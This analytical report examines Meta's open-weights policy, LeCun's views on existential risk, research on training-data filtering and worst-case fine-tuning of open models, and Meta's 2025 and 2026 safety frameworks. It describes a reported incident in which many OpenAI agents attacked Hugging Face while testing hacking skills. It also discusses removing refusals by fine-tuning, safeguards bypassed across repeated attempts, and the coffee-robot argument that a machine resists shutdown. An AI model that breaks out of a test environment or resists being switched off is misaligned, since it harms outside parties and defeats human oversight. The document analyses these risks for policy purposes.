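The example also overstates the closed model's safety, because it assumes that attackers can't use the model. The 2025 update reports tests in which sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, each succeeds about 7% of the time. A developer that runs the model on its own machines could cut off a suspicious user after two attempts, which would reduce the chance of success to about 13%, but nobody can cut off a user who has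 the weights.

In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg proposes another kind of head start, in which labs would give the government unfinished versions of new models, together with engineers, so that it could patch critical systems before the models come out. This would help defenders without delaying the release, but only for the systems the government checks. The proposal also makes sense only if defenders benefit from having a model before everyone else, which is the main security argument for delaying open weights.

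### Do outside researchers need the weights?

Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model behaves after someone has altered it, and O'Brien and colleagues published the models they trained so others could do this. But what researchers find in a published model mainly helps with the next one, since the developer can't correct the copies people already have.

A developer can also get some of this scrutiny without publishing a model's weights. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of biotechnology, to test a version that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. A company can still apply the mitigation condition after such a test, but it also chooses the testers. Once the weights are public, people the company would never have invited can test the model too, and some of them may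 be better at finding embarrassing faults.

### Should the world build on American models?

In 2025, Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had translated an early version of Llama into another language, French as far as he remembered. French people said it sounded like an American who had learned French. They didn't fault its grammar, but its responses seemed to reflect a slightly American view of the world. He said Meta had also found certain values in Chinese models, and that removing them took more than light fine-tuning. He argued that if people everywhere build on open models, it matters whose models they are.

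Patel doubted that one company's model would become a lasting standard. He argued that a developer who had built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, could easily switch to Llama 4, and that Llama had changed its own architecture between generations. Zuckerberg asked what Patel meant and then talked about values, but never explained why developers would be stuck with their first choice.

In his 2026 essay, he gives Patel some support by writing that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given price, and that labs copy each other's innovations within months. If so, an American lead in open models would last only as long as Americans kept publishing the best one. A weaker version of the argument remains, which is that at any given time many people will be using some open model, and its values and any weaknesses it plants in their code will matter to them. This was a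 practical concern by 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, describes the open models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the best American ones.

Zuckerberg also writes that even a two-month lead over other countries is incredibly valuable. But if an American company publishes its best model as soon as it is ready, Chinese labs get it the same day. In 2024, Patel had raised the possibility that China might use an open American design to catch up just before AI began to improve itself rapidly, and then win that race. He concluded that keeping one's options open was reasonable, and Zuckerberg agreed. A company can avoid giving away its lead by waiting some months before publishing each model.

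None of this makes an open model's misuse less dangerous. If an American model can help someone make a weapon, its American values do little to reduce the harm. The argument could justify publishing a good American model, but not one that fails a safety test, even if a Chinese model would fail it too.

### Can defenders keep up in biology?

Patel asked Zuckerberg whether everyone else would defend against a bioweapon by quickly researching a vaccine, and Zuckerberg later conceded that biology might not work like computer security. The hospital example shows why that concession matters. A software company can send a fix to every customer in a day, but people have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and then give it to each person. Suppose protecting half of the population takes five years, and protecting half of the rest takes another five. A twelve-month head start would then leave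 87% of people unprotected when attackers get an equally good model. Using a stronger AI to design the vaccine would shorten only part of this process.

Zuckerberg has since treated cybersecurity and biological risks differently. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he said in July 2026 that broad access could deal with cybersecurity threats, but that biological risks require governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment. In the August essay, he asks for "additional humility" about biology because there are few precedents. He points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. If harmful examples emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy".

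The historical record is some comfort, but it comes from a time when an attacker needed rare skills. Suppose that one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, wants to start an epidemic, and that one person in 100,000 knows how. If wanting to and knowing how are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.008, so we would expect almost no attacks. If an AI lets one person in a hundred do it, the expected number rises to eight. These figures are made up, but they show why we can't infer from the lack of past attacks that no such jump is coming.

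Waiting for examples of harm is also a poor plan for open weights in particular, because Meta could then change its strategy only for models it hadn't yet published.

Zuckerberg's other suggestions are better suited to biological threats. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. Both measures would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

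Open AI tools in biology include specialized research tools as well as language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), covers these specialized tools. BISI's briefing on the report, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. About 14% of the best-performing tools therefore fall into both categories. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Withholding a chatbot's weights does not restrict access to these tools, though it may deny an attacker the help he needs to use them.

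### Can a developer leave dangerous knowledge out?

Zuckerberg's suggestion to keep certain knowledge out of training is attractive for open weights because it doesn't rely on refusals, which an attacker can remove. A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen couldn't explain how to do it, even with its refusals removed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. They trained one model on the full collection of text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons. In the stricter version, a program discarded every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main collection. In the milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of these documents and put the harmless ones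 back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that the training required.

The researchers then asked the models questions from a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should give 25%, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore left out the questions that three other models could answer from the answers alone, and ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the four options together. The filtered models did no better than chance in that version, and their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

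They also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, but the models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. So Zuckerberg's proposal can work, at least on a small scale, and it gives developers a safeguard that is much harder to undo than a refusal.

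There are several limits, most of which the researchers point out themselves:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with the question, for instance through a search tool. An additional safeguard helped with this, but no defence held against the strongest combination of attacks that the researchers tried.
- An attacker who can do a little further training can probably do a lot more than 10,000 steps. The researchers think that finding good text to train on may be the bigger obstacle.
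- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce toxic text.
- The models were small, handled only text and answered factual questions. Muse Spark Open has 118 times as many parameters.

The first of these may become more serious as models improve. If dangerous information is easy to find, an attacker can look it up, and a weak model that repeats it adds little. But in Patel's Petri dish example, the model looks at a failed experiment and works out what went wrong. A model that reasons well enough might do this using a few papers the attacker gives it.

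OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests but was trained without this cut to its biology data. After the researchers had trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut. A model can probably learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it, so a developer may have to remove nearly all of them, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

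That makes the model less useful to legitimate users, since a biologist working on vaccines may need the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter the training data and give trusted users access to a separate database. With open weights, the developer can't limit the database to trusted users. By 2026, Zuckerberg had become more reluctant to restrict models. He still wanted labs to reduce biological risks in their models, but he warned that restricting capabilities leads to centralisation and said that people need scientific capabilities to make the world safer in the long term.

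According to O'Brien and colleagues, several developers, including Meta, had mentioned filtering their training data by 2025. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far Meta has followed Zuckerberg's suggestion.

### How dangerous can an attacker make an open model?

heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the 2026 edition, summarises the experts' view of safeguards: they are improving, people can still get around them, and open-weight models are particularly vulnerable. A developer who wants to know how much harm a model could do should therefore test it without its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues did this with the larger gpt-oss model. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who can't build such a model from scratch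 but can train an existing one further. They then removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as good as they could make it at biology and at hacking.

OpenAI's internal policy sets a "High" threshold, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Even after the additional training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below this threshold. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lost on the others. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill close to what Patel's smallpox grower would need. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

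The researchers also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the open models that people could already download. On SecureBio's tests, the altered version scored about three to five points higher than a model from DeepSeek with web access. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. The real difference may be smaller, because the researchers didn't give the competing models the same extra training.

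This is good evidence that publishing gpt-oss added little danger in August 2025, and it supports Zuckerberg's general view that a company can publish a strong model responsibly. But it covers only one model, and a company that publishes a stronger one needs to run the test again. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, and open models have been less than a year behind closed ones.

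Comparing a model only with existing open models can also mislead a developer. If ten companies each publish a model that scores five points higher than the last, together they raise the score by 50 points, though each can truthfully say it added only five. A company that relies only on this comparison could keep publishing more dangerous models indefinitely. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against a fixed threshold.

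## What did Yann LeCun say about existential risk, and did he speak for Meta?

Yann LeCun doesn't think AI threatens humanity's survival. He said so for years as Meta's chief AI scientist, but he spoke for himself on this question. Zuckerberg was more cautious about what Meta might have to withhold. LeCun has since left Meta and hasn't softened his views.

LeCun gave his fullest explanation in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), which a podcast page for the episode, *Yann Lecun* (2024), dates to 7 March 2024. He argued that language models lack abilities that human-level intelligence needs, and that a more intelligent machine wouldn't want to dominate anyone. He said AI would improve gradually, so engineers could correct their mistakes and build guardrails into a machine's goals. He thought control of AI by a few companies was a far greater danger.

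### What language models are missing

LeCun named four things an intelligent system must be able to do: understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He said language models could do these only in a very primitive way, if at all. He blamed this partly on their training data. A large model at the time learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much.

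Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain more knowledge than a byte of video. He thought a model could work out gravity from enough jokes about dropped cups. LeCun replied that people don't write down what everybody knows, and that most of what babies learn by watching isn't in any text.

Even if LeCun is right, this argument shows only that current language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He expects people to build machines that can do all four things, and he has spent years trying to build them himself. His case that those machines will be safe depends on his other arguments.

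A model might also do serious harm without human-level intelligence. When Fridman asked about bioweapons, LeCun said that, according to a growing number of studies, a language model doesn't help someone who already has a search engine and a library. He added that instructions aren't enough, since 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked. This was a reasonable answer in early 2024. But a model that can work out why an experiment failed, as in Patel's smallpox example, would supply some of the experience that instructions leave out. OpenAI was taking that possibility seriously by the summer of 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology.

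### How have his forecasts about language models held up?

LeCun has repeatedly underestimated language models. In January 2022, in an earlier interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily handle such questions a year after the interview. LeCun was talking about training on text alone, and GPT-4 could also process images, but it probably didn't need pictures to learn that things move with the table they stand on. LeCun also said language models couldn't learn to clear a table, which is much harder than answering the question.

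In 2024, LeCun argued that long answers tend to go wrong because each token might take the model out of the set of reasonable answers. If each token has an independent chance *e* of doing so, an answer of *n* tokens is still good with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 0.1%, that probability is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000.

LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", and it now looks wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. If such a task takes the model 100,000 tokens, independent errors would have to occur fewer than seven times per million tokens to allow that success rate. More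 plausibly, the model makes mistakes and then fixes them, for instance when a program it has written doesn't run.

LeCun also expected that within a few years there would be many systems that plan their answers, but said their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of language models. Companies began to release reasoning models in late 2024. These use more computation on harder problems, but they are still language models, trained to write out long workings before they answer. LeCun himself had pointed out that a language model's total computation grows with the number of tokens it produces, and reasoning models rely on this. So he was right that such systems would come, but they didn't need a new design. A different design might still do the same work with less computation, as he believes.

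By October 2026, LeCun was saying that current AI merely reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He told an audience in Seoul this, as Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The software exception is a big one, because much of AI research consists of writing software.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun says he was surprised that a simple form of prediction works so well for text. He had promoted self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, but hadn't expected it to succeed mainly with language. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complains in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun dismissed his criticisms and later adopted them.

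LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more", a forecast nobody can fully check before 2034. His record with language models is a reason not to rely on that long timetable, though it doesn't prove him wrong. The gradual correction he expects would need at least some of that time.

### Would an intelligent machine want to dominate?

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was "preposterous" to fear that AI will treat humans as humans have treated less intelligent species. He argued that a wish to dominate doesn't come with intelligence and that someone would have to build it in. In his view, evolution gave that wish to social animals such as humans, chimpanzees and wolves, but not to orangutans, which he considers almost as smart as people. He said developers have plenty of incentives to make their machines submissive.

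He is probably right about where the wish comes from, but a machine can resist people without having it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, has similarly argued that gaining control is a useful step towards almost any goal.

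LeCun had accepted much of this in an August 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*. Fridman asked about HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. LeCun didn't think HAL was evil. He said a machine with enough power will do damaging things to achieve its objective if people don't give it constraints, such as not killing anyone. His answer to Russell, then, is that developers should add the constraints. In 2019, he thought it wasn't yet worth asking how to design them, because nobody had built an autonomous intelligent machine.

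The question became practical seven years later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Their behavior was much closer to that of Russell's coffee robot than to that of a chimpanzee fighting for status.

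According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun blames such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain an agent during a test. A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do, and developers can't keep an agent in a sandbox once they want it to do useful work outside.

### Can engineers correct AI as they corrected jet engines?

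LeCun told Fridman that superintelligence will arrive gradually, not in a single event where somebody discovers the secret and switches on a machine. He said engineers will first build systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, then improve the systems and their guardrails together. When a guardrail is wrong and a system does something unexpected, they will correct it. He compared this to turbojets, which engineers made highly reliable over decades without a general principle of turbojet safety. He said manufacturers have no separate safety group, because making an engine better also makes it safer.

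He also expects many groups to be doing this at once, so if one AI goes rogue, others can act as police. He doesn't think anyone will get far ahead, because once people know something is possible, they soon copy it. By his account, others took three months to reproduce AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

Gradual progress would help, since people can learn from small failures before they face large ones. But manufacturers had help making air travel safe, from aviation authorities who have to approve an engine before it carries passengers and independent investigators who examine crashes. AI companies also have less time to learn from one model before they release the next. Bengio takes nearly the opposite view of the current pace, as the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* indicates, and he worries that society isn't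 ready. Unlike a jet engine, a sufficiently capable model might behave better because an inspector is watching, which was Patel's worry about Llama 4.

LeCun's comparison also fits poorly with his support for open weights. An airline can ground its planes and replace a faulty part, but Meta can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so correcting flaws after release works better for closed models than for the open ones he wants companies to publish.

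In Seoul, LeCun repeated the comparison and, as Park reports, said AI development is safer than building jets if people set appropriate safety standards. That condition puts him closer to his critics than he sounds, because much of the dispute is about whether companies in a hurry will follow such standards.

### Guardrails inside the objective

In March 2024, LeCun agreed with critics that language models are "not controllable". He wanted to replace them with what he called objective-driven AI, which would work roughly as follows:

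1. The system forms an abstract representation of a possible answer or plan.
2. A neural network gives it a score, which is zero for a good answer and higher for a worse one.
3. The system adjusts the representation step by step to lower the score.
4. Only then does it turn the result into words or actions.

Guardrails would be additional terms in a plan's score, so a plan that harms someone would score badly even if it did the job well. LeCun's examples were to obey humans, and not to obey them if this would hurt other humans. The advantage is that the system would check every plan against its guardrails, whereas a language model has only learned to refuse certain requests and may fail on an unusual prompt.

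The system still has to detect harm. LeCun told Fridman that a planning system can go wrong because its objective doesn't express what people want or because it wrongly predicts what its actions will do. Searching for a good plan can make such errors worse. If the system evaluates a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the guardrails catch 99.9% of the harmful ones, ten still get through. If harmful shortcuts do the job best, the system will choose one of those ten, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them.

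LeCun said there was no silver bullet for designing guardrails and no mathematical proof that they would be safe, but he thought it was ridiculous to think that getting them slightly wrong would kill everyone. Whether a small mistake could do that depends on how much power the system has when the mistake shows up. In 2019, he compared guardrails to laws, which people have been writing for millennia to shape each other's behaviour. But laws work partly because no lawbreaker is much stronger than everyone else combined, and a superintelligent machine might be.

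LeCun wanted guardrails of this kind in open models too. Someone with the weights and the code could probably set the guardrail cost to zero, which may be even easier than removing a language model's refusals.

He has also become more confident about language models. In Seoul, he said developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, which is a more modest claim than saying people can control them.

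### Is control by a few companies the greater danger?

LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". Zuckerberg's version of this argument is mainly about institutions with overwhelmingly powerful AI, while LeCun was more concerned with what people read and hear. He expects AI assistants to mediate everything people do online. If they all come from a few companies on the American west coast, those companies will control everyone's "information diet".

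LeCun doesn't think a company can solve the problem of bias by making its assistant neutral, because people disagree about what counts as bias. He wants there to be many different assistants, just as there are many different newspapers. Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many groups can adapt one if its weights are public. He mentioned a project by the founder of Infosys, an Indian technology company, to make Llama 2 speak all 22 official languages of India. He also mentioned a former colleague who wanted to give people in Senegal medical information in their local languages.

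These are good reasons to publish capable models, but they don't show that the risk of extinction is small. They also don't require companies to publish every model, since an assistant can give medical advice in a Senegalese language without being exceptionally good at hacking.

Like Zuckerberg, LeCun expects other people's AI to keep bad actors in check. If a foreign government uses AI to manipulate voters, he expects the voters' own assistants to block it, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This might work for propaganda, because an assistant can filter messages before the voter sees them, but it can't filter out a virus before it infects someone.

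### Was this Meta's position?

LeCun made much the same business case for open weights as Zuckerberg. He told Fridman that Meta could still earn money from services, such as letting a pizza place take orders through an AI on WhatsApp. He also said that if outsiders built something useful with Llama, Meta could buy it.

LeCun had less to do with Llama's development than his title suggests. When Fridman asked about future versions, LeCun said he hoped they would learn from video and be able to plan, but he didn't know when his kind of research would reach Llama: "I don't know. I can't tell you." A few weeks before Meta released Llama 3, he was advising anyone interested in human-level AI to "abandon the idea of generative AI", which a company spokesman would be unlikely to say. He had argued for publishing Llama 2, but Zuckerberg made the decision.

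Zuckerberg's interview with Patel came six weeks after LeCun's with Fridman, so it is easy to compare what they were saying at the time.

| Question | LeCun | Zuckerberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is AI an existential risk? | No. The scenarios rest on assumptions that are "mostly false" (2024) | Patel had "a fair point", but Meta focused on harms it could already see (2024) |
| Will AI improve suddenly? | No. Progress will be gradual and others will copy it (2024) | Unlikely, because chips and energy limit it (2024) |
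| Can language models lead to human-level AI? | No. They lack essential components (2024) | He didn't share LeCun's doubts publicly, and Meta was building coding and research agents to advance Llama (2025) |
| Should safety concerns keep models closed? | Keeping AI "under lock and key" would lead to a very bad future (2024) | Meta would withhold a model if publishing it seemed irresponsible (2024) |

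LeCun and Zuckerberg agreed about a lot, especially the value of openness. But Zuckerberg was prepared to withhold a model under certain conditions, and anyone who took LeCun's interview as Meta's policy would have missed those conditions.

### What has he said since leaving?

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. That company, AMI Labs, works on AI that models the physical world. He had used "AMI" as a name for human-level AI in the 2024 interview.

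His views on danger have stayed the same or become blunter. In September 2026, he spoke at Sciences Po in Paris after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to slow down. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that LeCun rejected the call and described language models as very limited. Two weeks later, Fortune published an interview with him and reported in its headline that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and considered Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

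LeCun has left Meta and still plays down the danger, so he probably believes what he says. In 2024, it was reasonable to suspect that he said it because Meta benefited from publishing its models. He now has a new commercial interest, since AMI Labs will attract money more easily if investors think that language models are a dead end. This is a better reason to be careful with his forecasts about language models than with his views on extinction.

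LeCun has also attacked his opponents' motives. At Sciences Po, he said their warnings were partly a way to wrap themselves in ethics, and spoke of an enormous superiority complex. Constantin reports that he called effective altruism "super toxic". The movement tries to do as much good as possible, and some of its members prioritize preventing AI catastrophes. He may be right about some of these people, but their motives don't affect whether Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to resist being switched off.

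Meta launched its first model without open weights a few months after LeCun left, but it might have done so even if he had stayed.

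## What did Meta put in writing about withholding a model?

Meta published written thresholds in its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, less than ten months after Patel asked Zuckerberg for them. Meta (2025) named the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and promised not to release a model that significantly helps someone cause one, unless safeguards reduce the risk. This is more definite than Zuckerberg's mitigation condition, but Meta's managers decide how much help is significant. The 2025 framework labelled its "high" risk level "Do not release". Meta revised the policy in April 2026 and has since released, with safeguards, at least two versions of Muse Spark that it rated "high" before safeguards.

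### Which catastrophes does the framework cover?

The framework applies only to Meta's most advanced models. Meta included a catastrophe if it could describe a plausible route to it and simulate part of that route. The harm also had to be devastating, impossible to achieve in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. Six outcomes met these criteria in 2025:

- An AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network with no human help.
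- An AI finds and exploits critical, unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them.
- Automated long-running scams cause widespread economic damage.
- People with low or moderate skills obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- Skilled groups obtain biological weapons as harmful as the worst known agents.
- Skilled groups develop new biological weapons with a high impact.

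For each outcome, Meta, sometimes with outside experts, writes threat scenarios that describe how an attacker would use the model for an essential part of the plan. They also list the abilities a model would need. In the scenario for software flaws, the AI finds and exploits weaknesses that would take a team of human experts a month or more, for much less than the black-market price. Meta keeps the detailed steps private.

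Meta concludes that nobody can use a model to cause the catastrophe if the model can't enable the essential part. That conclusion is correct only if every route to the catastrophe includes that part, so the method depends on Meta's experts thinking of all the routes.

### What happens at each risk level?

Under the 2025 framework, a model is "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the setting where it plans to use the model. Meta then stops development and limits access to a few experts. It also protects the model against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

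Meta rates a model "high" risk if it gives significant help with a threat scenario but doesn't enable anyone to complete it. Meta doesn't release such a model, and tries to reduce the risk to "moderate". It can release a "moderate" risk model, which gives no significant help. Meta's leadership makes the final decision and can ask for more tests or safeguards.

One of the biological scenarios is close to Patel's smallpox example. In it, small groups with low or moderate skills consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. The abilities Meta lists include reproducing complete procedures and interpreting scientific images, so a model that can explain a failed Petri dish would have at least some of them. It would go through the 2025 procedure roughly as follows:

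1. Meta chooses comparable models and uses them to estimate what the new model will be able to do.
2. It tests an early version for the listed abilities. If the model can't interpret the Petri dish, Meta continues training and tests it again later.
3. If the model can, Meta examines how much it would help a real group. It might run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose that 20 of 50 people complete a harmless test procedure with the new model, and five of 50 without it.
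4. Experts and senior managers judge whether this difference is significant. If they think it is, the model is probably "high", since some people succeeded without it. If nobody had, it might be "critical".
5. If the model is "high", Meta adds safeguards and releases it only if they reduce the risk to "moderate". If it is "critical", Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining the virus. If it finds one, it adds a new threat scenario to the framework, and the model can move down to "high".

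The last step makes some sense, because an attacker has to get past every barrier, but it also lets Meta change the test after seeing a model fail it.

The comparison group in step 3 matters even more. If 18 of 50 people already succeed with a rival's published model, Meta's model helps only two more, and Meta could call it "moderate" and publish it. The total danger could keep growing, as with the ten companies that each add five points.

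### Did this make Zuckerberg's condition checkable?

Meta's written framework partly allows outsiders to check its decisions. If a researcher showed that amateurs could do difficult laboratory work with a Llama model, the researcher could ask Meta how it had rated that scenario, which the framework names. In 2024, the researcher could only have asked whether Zuckerberg felt that the release was irresponsible. The framework is also broader than what he told Patel, because it restricts releases of closed models too.

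But Meta gave no number for "significant" help and had no fixed set of tests. It argued that the science wasn't good enough for definitive numbers, which was a fair point in early 2025. It could still have published provisional ones, as it did a year later.

The 2025 framework also left open what counts as mitigation. Meta's examples included fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking by location and a staged release to prepare the outside world. Filters and location blocks don't work for open weights. Meta said its tests would account for the type of release and the tools an attacker might add, but it didn't say whether a model's refusals had to survive fine-tuning.

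Meta had an early chance to apply the policy with Llama 4, two of whose models were public by the end of April 2025. If the framework covered them, Meta must have judged their remaining risk to be "moderate". But it may not have covered them, because it was meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Zuckerberg placed only one Llama 4 model, Behemoth, near the frontier, and it wasn't out yet. The release of the two smaller models is therefore weak evidence of how strictly Meta would apply its thresholds.

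### What changed in April 2026?

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The next day, Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in a post titled *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations |
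| High | The model gives significant help with a threat scenario but doesn't enable it. Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. Release | The model couldn't substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Deploy |

Meta has changed its rules less than its labels, though the new labels sound like a retreat. In 2025, Meta could already release a "high" model once safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate". It still has to stop developing a "critical" model until it has safeguards that work, though it no longer uses the word "stop".

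Meta has also made the thresholds easier to reach. A model used to reach one only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model. Now it only has to "substantially contribute", meaning it is a material factor in the outcome. Meta also now rates each model before adding safeguards, so outsiders can learn how dangerous Meta thinks the model would be without safeguards, which matters most for open weights.

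These changes address two criticisms of the first version. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* praised Meta for publishing a framework, but objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear and that the policy covered only misuse by people. Meta defined the word in its glossary, but a model could hardly meet that definition if a rival had an equally good model. In 2026, Meta replaced "uniquely" in most places and added a third kind of risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI. The change log lists both changes without mentioning any critics.

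Meta has also partly dealt with the problem of rival models. It now asks whether an outcome would be possible without any general-purpose AI, so a catastrophe isn't removed from the list just because another company's model makes it possible. But under Meta's definition of an uplift study, the comparison group can still use existing AI models.

The most important change for open weights is that Meta assumes attackers can train an open model further, not just send it clever prompts as they would a closed one. Before publishing weights, Meta itself therefore has to train the model in the dangerous field to estimate how capable an attacker could make it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Safeguards have to withstand attacks that are realistic for the type of release, so refusals that anyone can remove by fine-tuning would no longer count as sufficient mitigation for an open model. In effect,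 this answers the question Zuckerberg left open in 2024.

Meta also published numbers for its hacking tests. It first gives a model simple challenges and counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and moves on to harder tests, which decide the final rating. A model with only a 13% chance of success per attempt would reach 75%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 75%. In the harder tests, a model is rated "high" if, for example, it takes over a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms.

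The numbers for biological safeguards are less demanding. Meta's example criterion requires a model to refuse, or answer safely, at least 80% of dangerous questions in a test called BioTIER, but only 40% under typical attacks. Meta says it may raise the requirement for more capable models or riskier releases.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and a director of alignment and risk who works under him now make the decisions. Naming them makes it clearer who is responsible, but Wang also has an interest in releasing Meta's models. The plan to let independent directors approve the safety criteria came four months later.

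Meta still has no threshold for a model that copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. It lists this among the dangers it is investigating and considers the available tests for them too immature.

### What did Meta's tests of Muse find?

The 2026 framework commits Meta to a preparedness report for each new frontier model, explaining its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for release. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April 2026. Meta rated the model "high" for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out one of the threat scenarios. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Two years earlier, Patel had thought models were very far from being able to do the kind of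 troubleshooting in his smallpox example.

With safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". The deployed system, meaning the model plus its safeguards, refused 98% of the dangerous questions in BioTIER. Meta also set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over long periods. These are reasonable protections for a closed model. But the report couldn't justify publishing the weights, because it didn't cover attackers who fine-tune the model, since nobody outside Meta had the weights, and it left a full assessment of new biological weapons for later releases.

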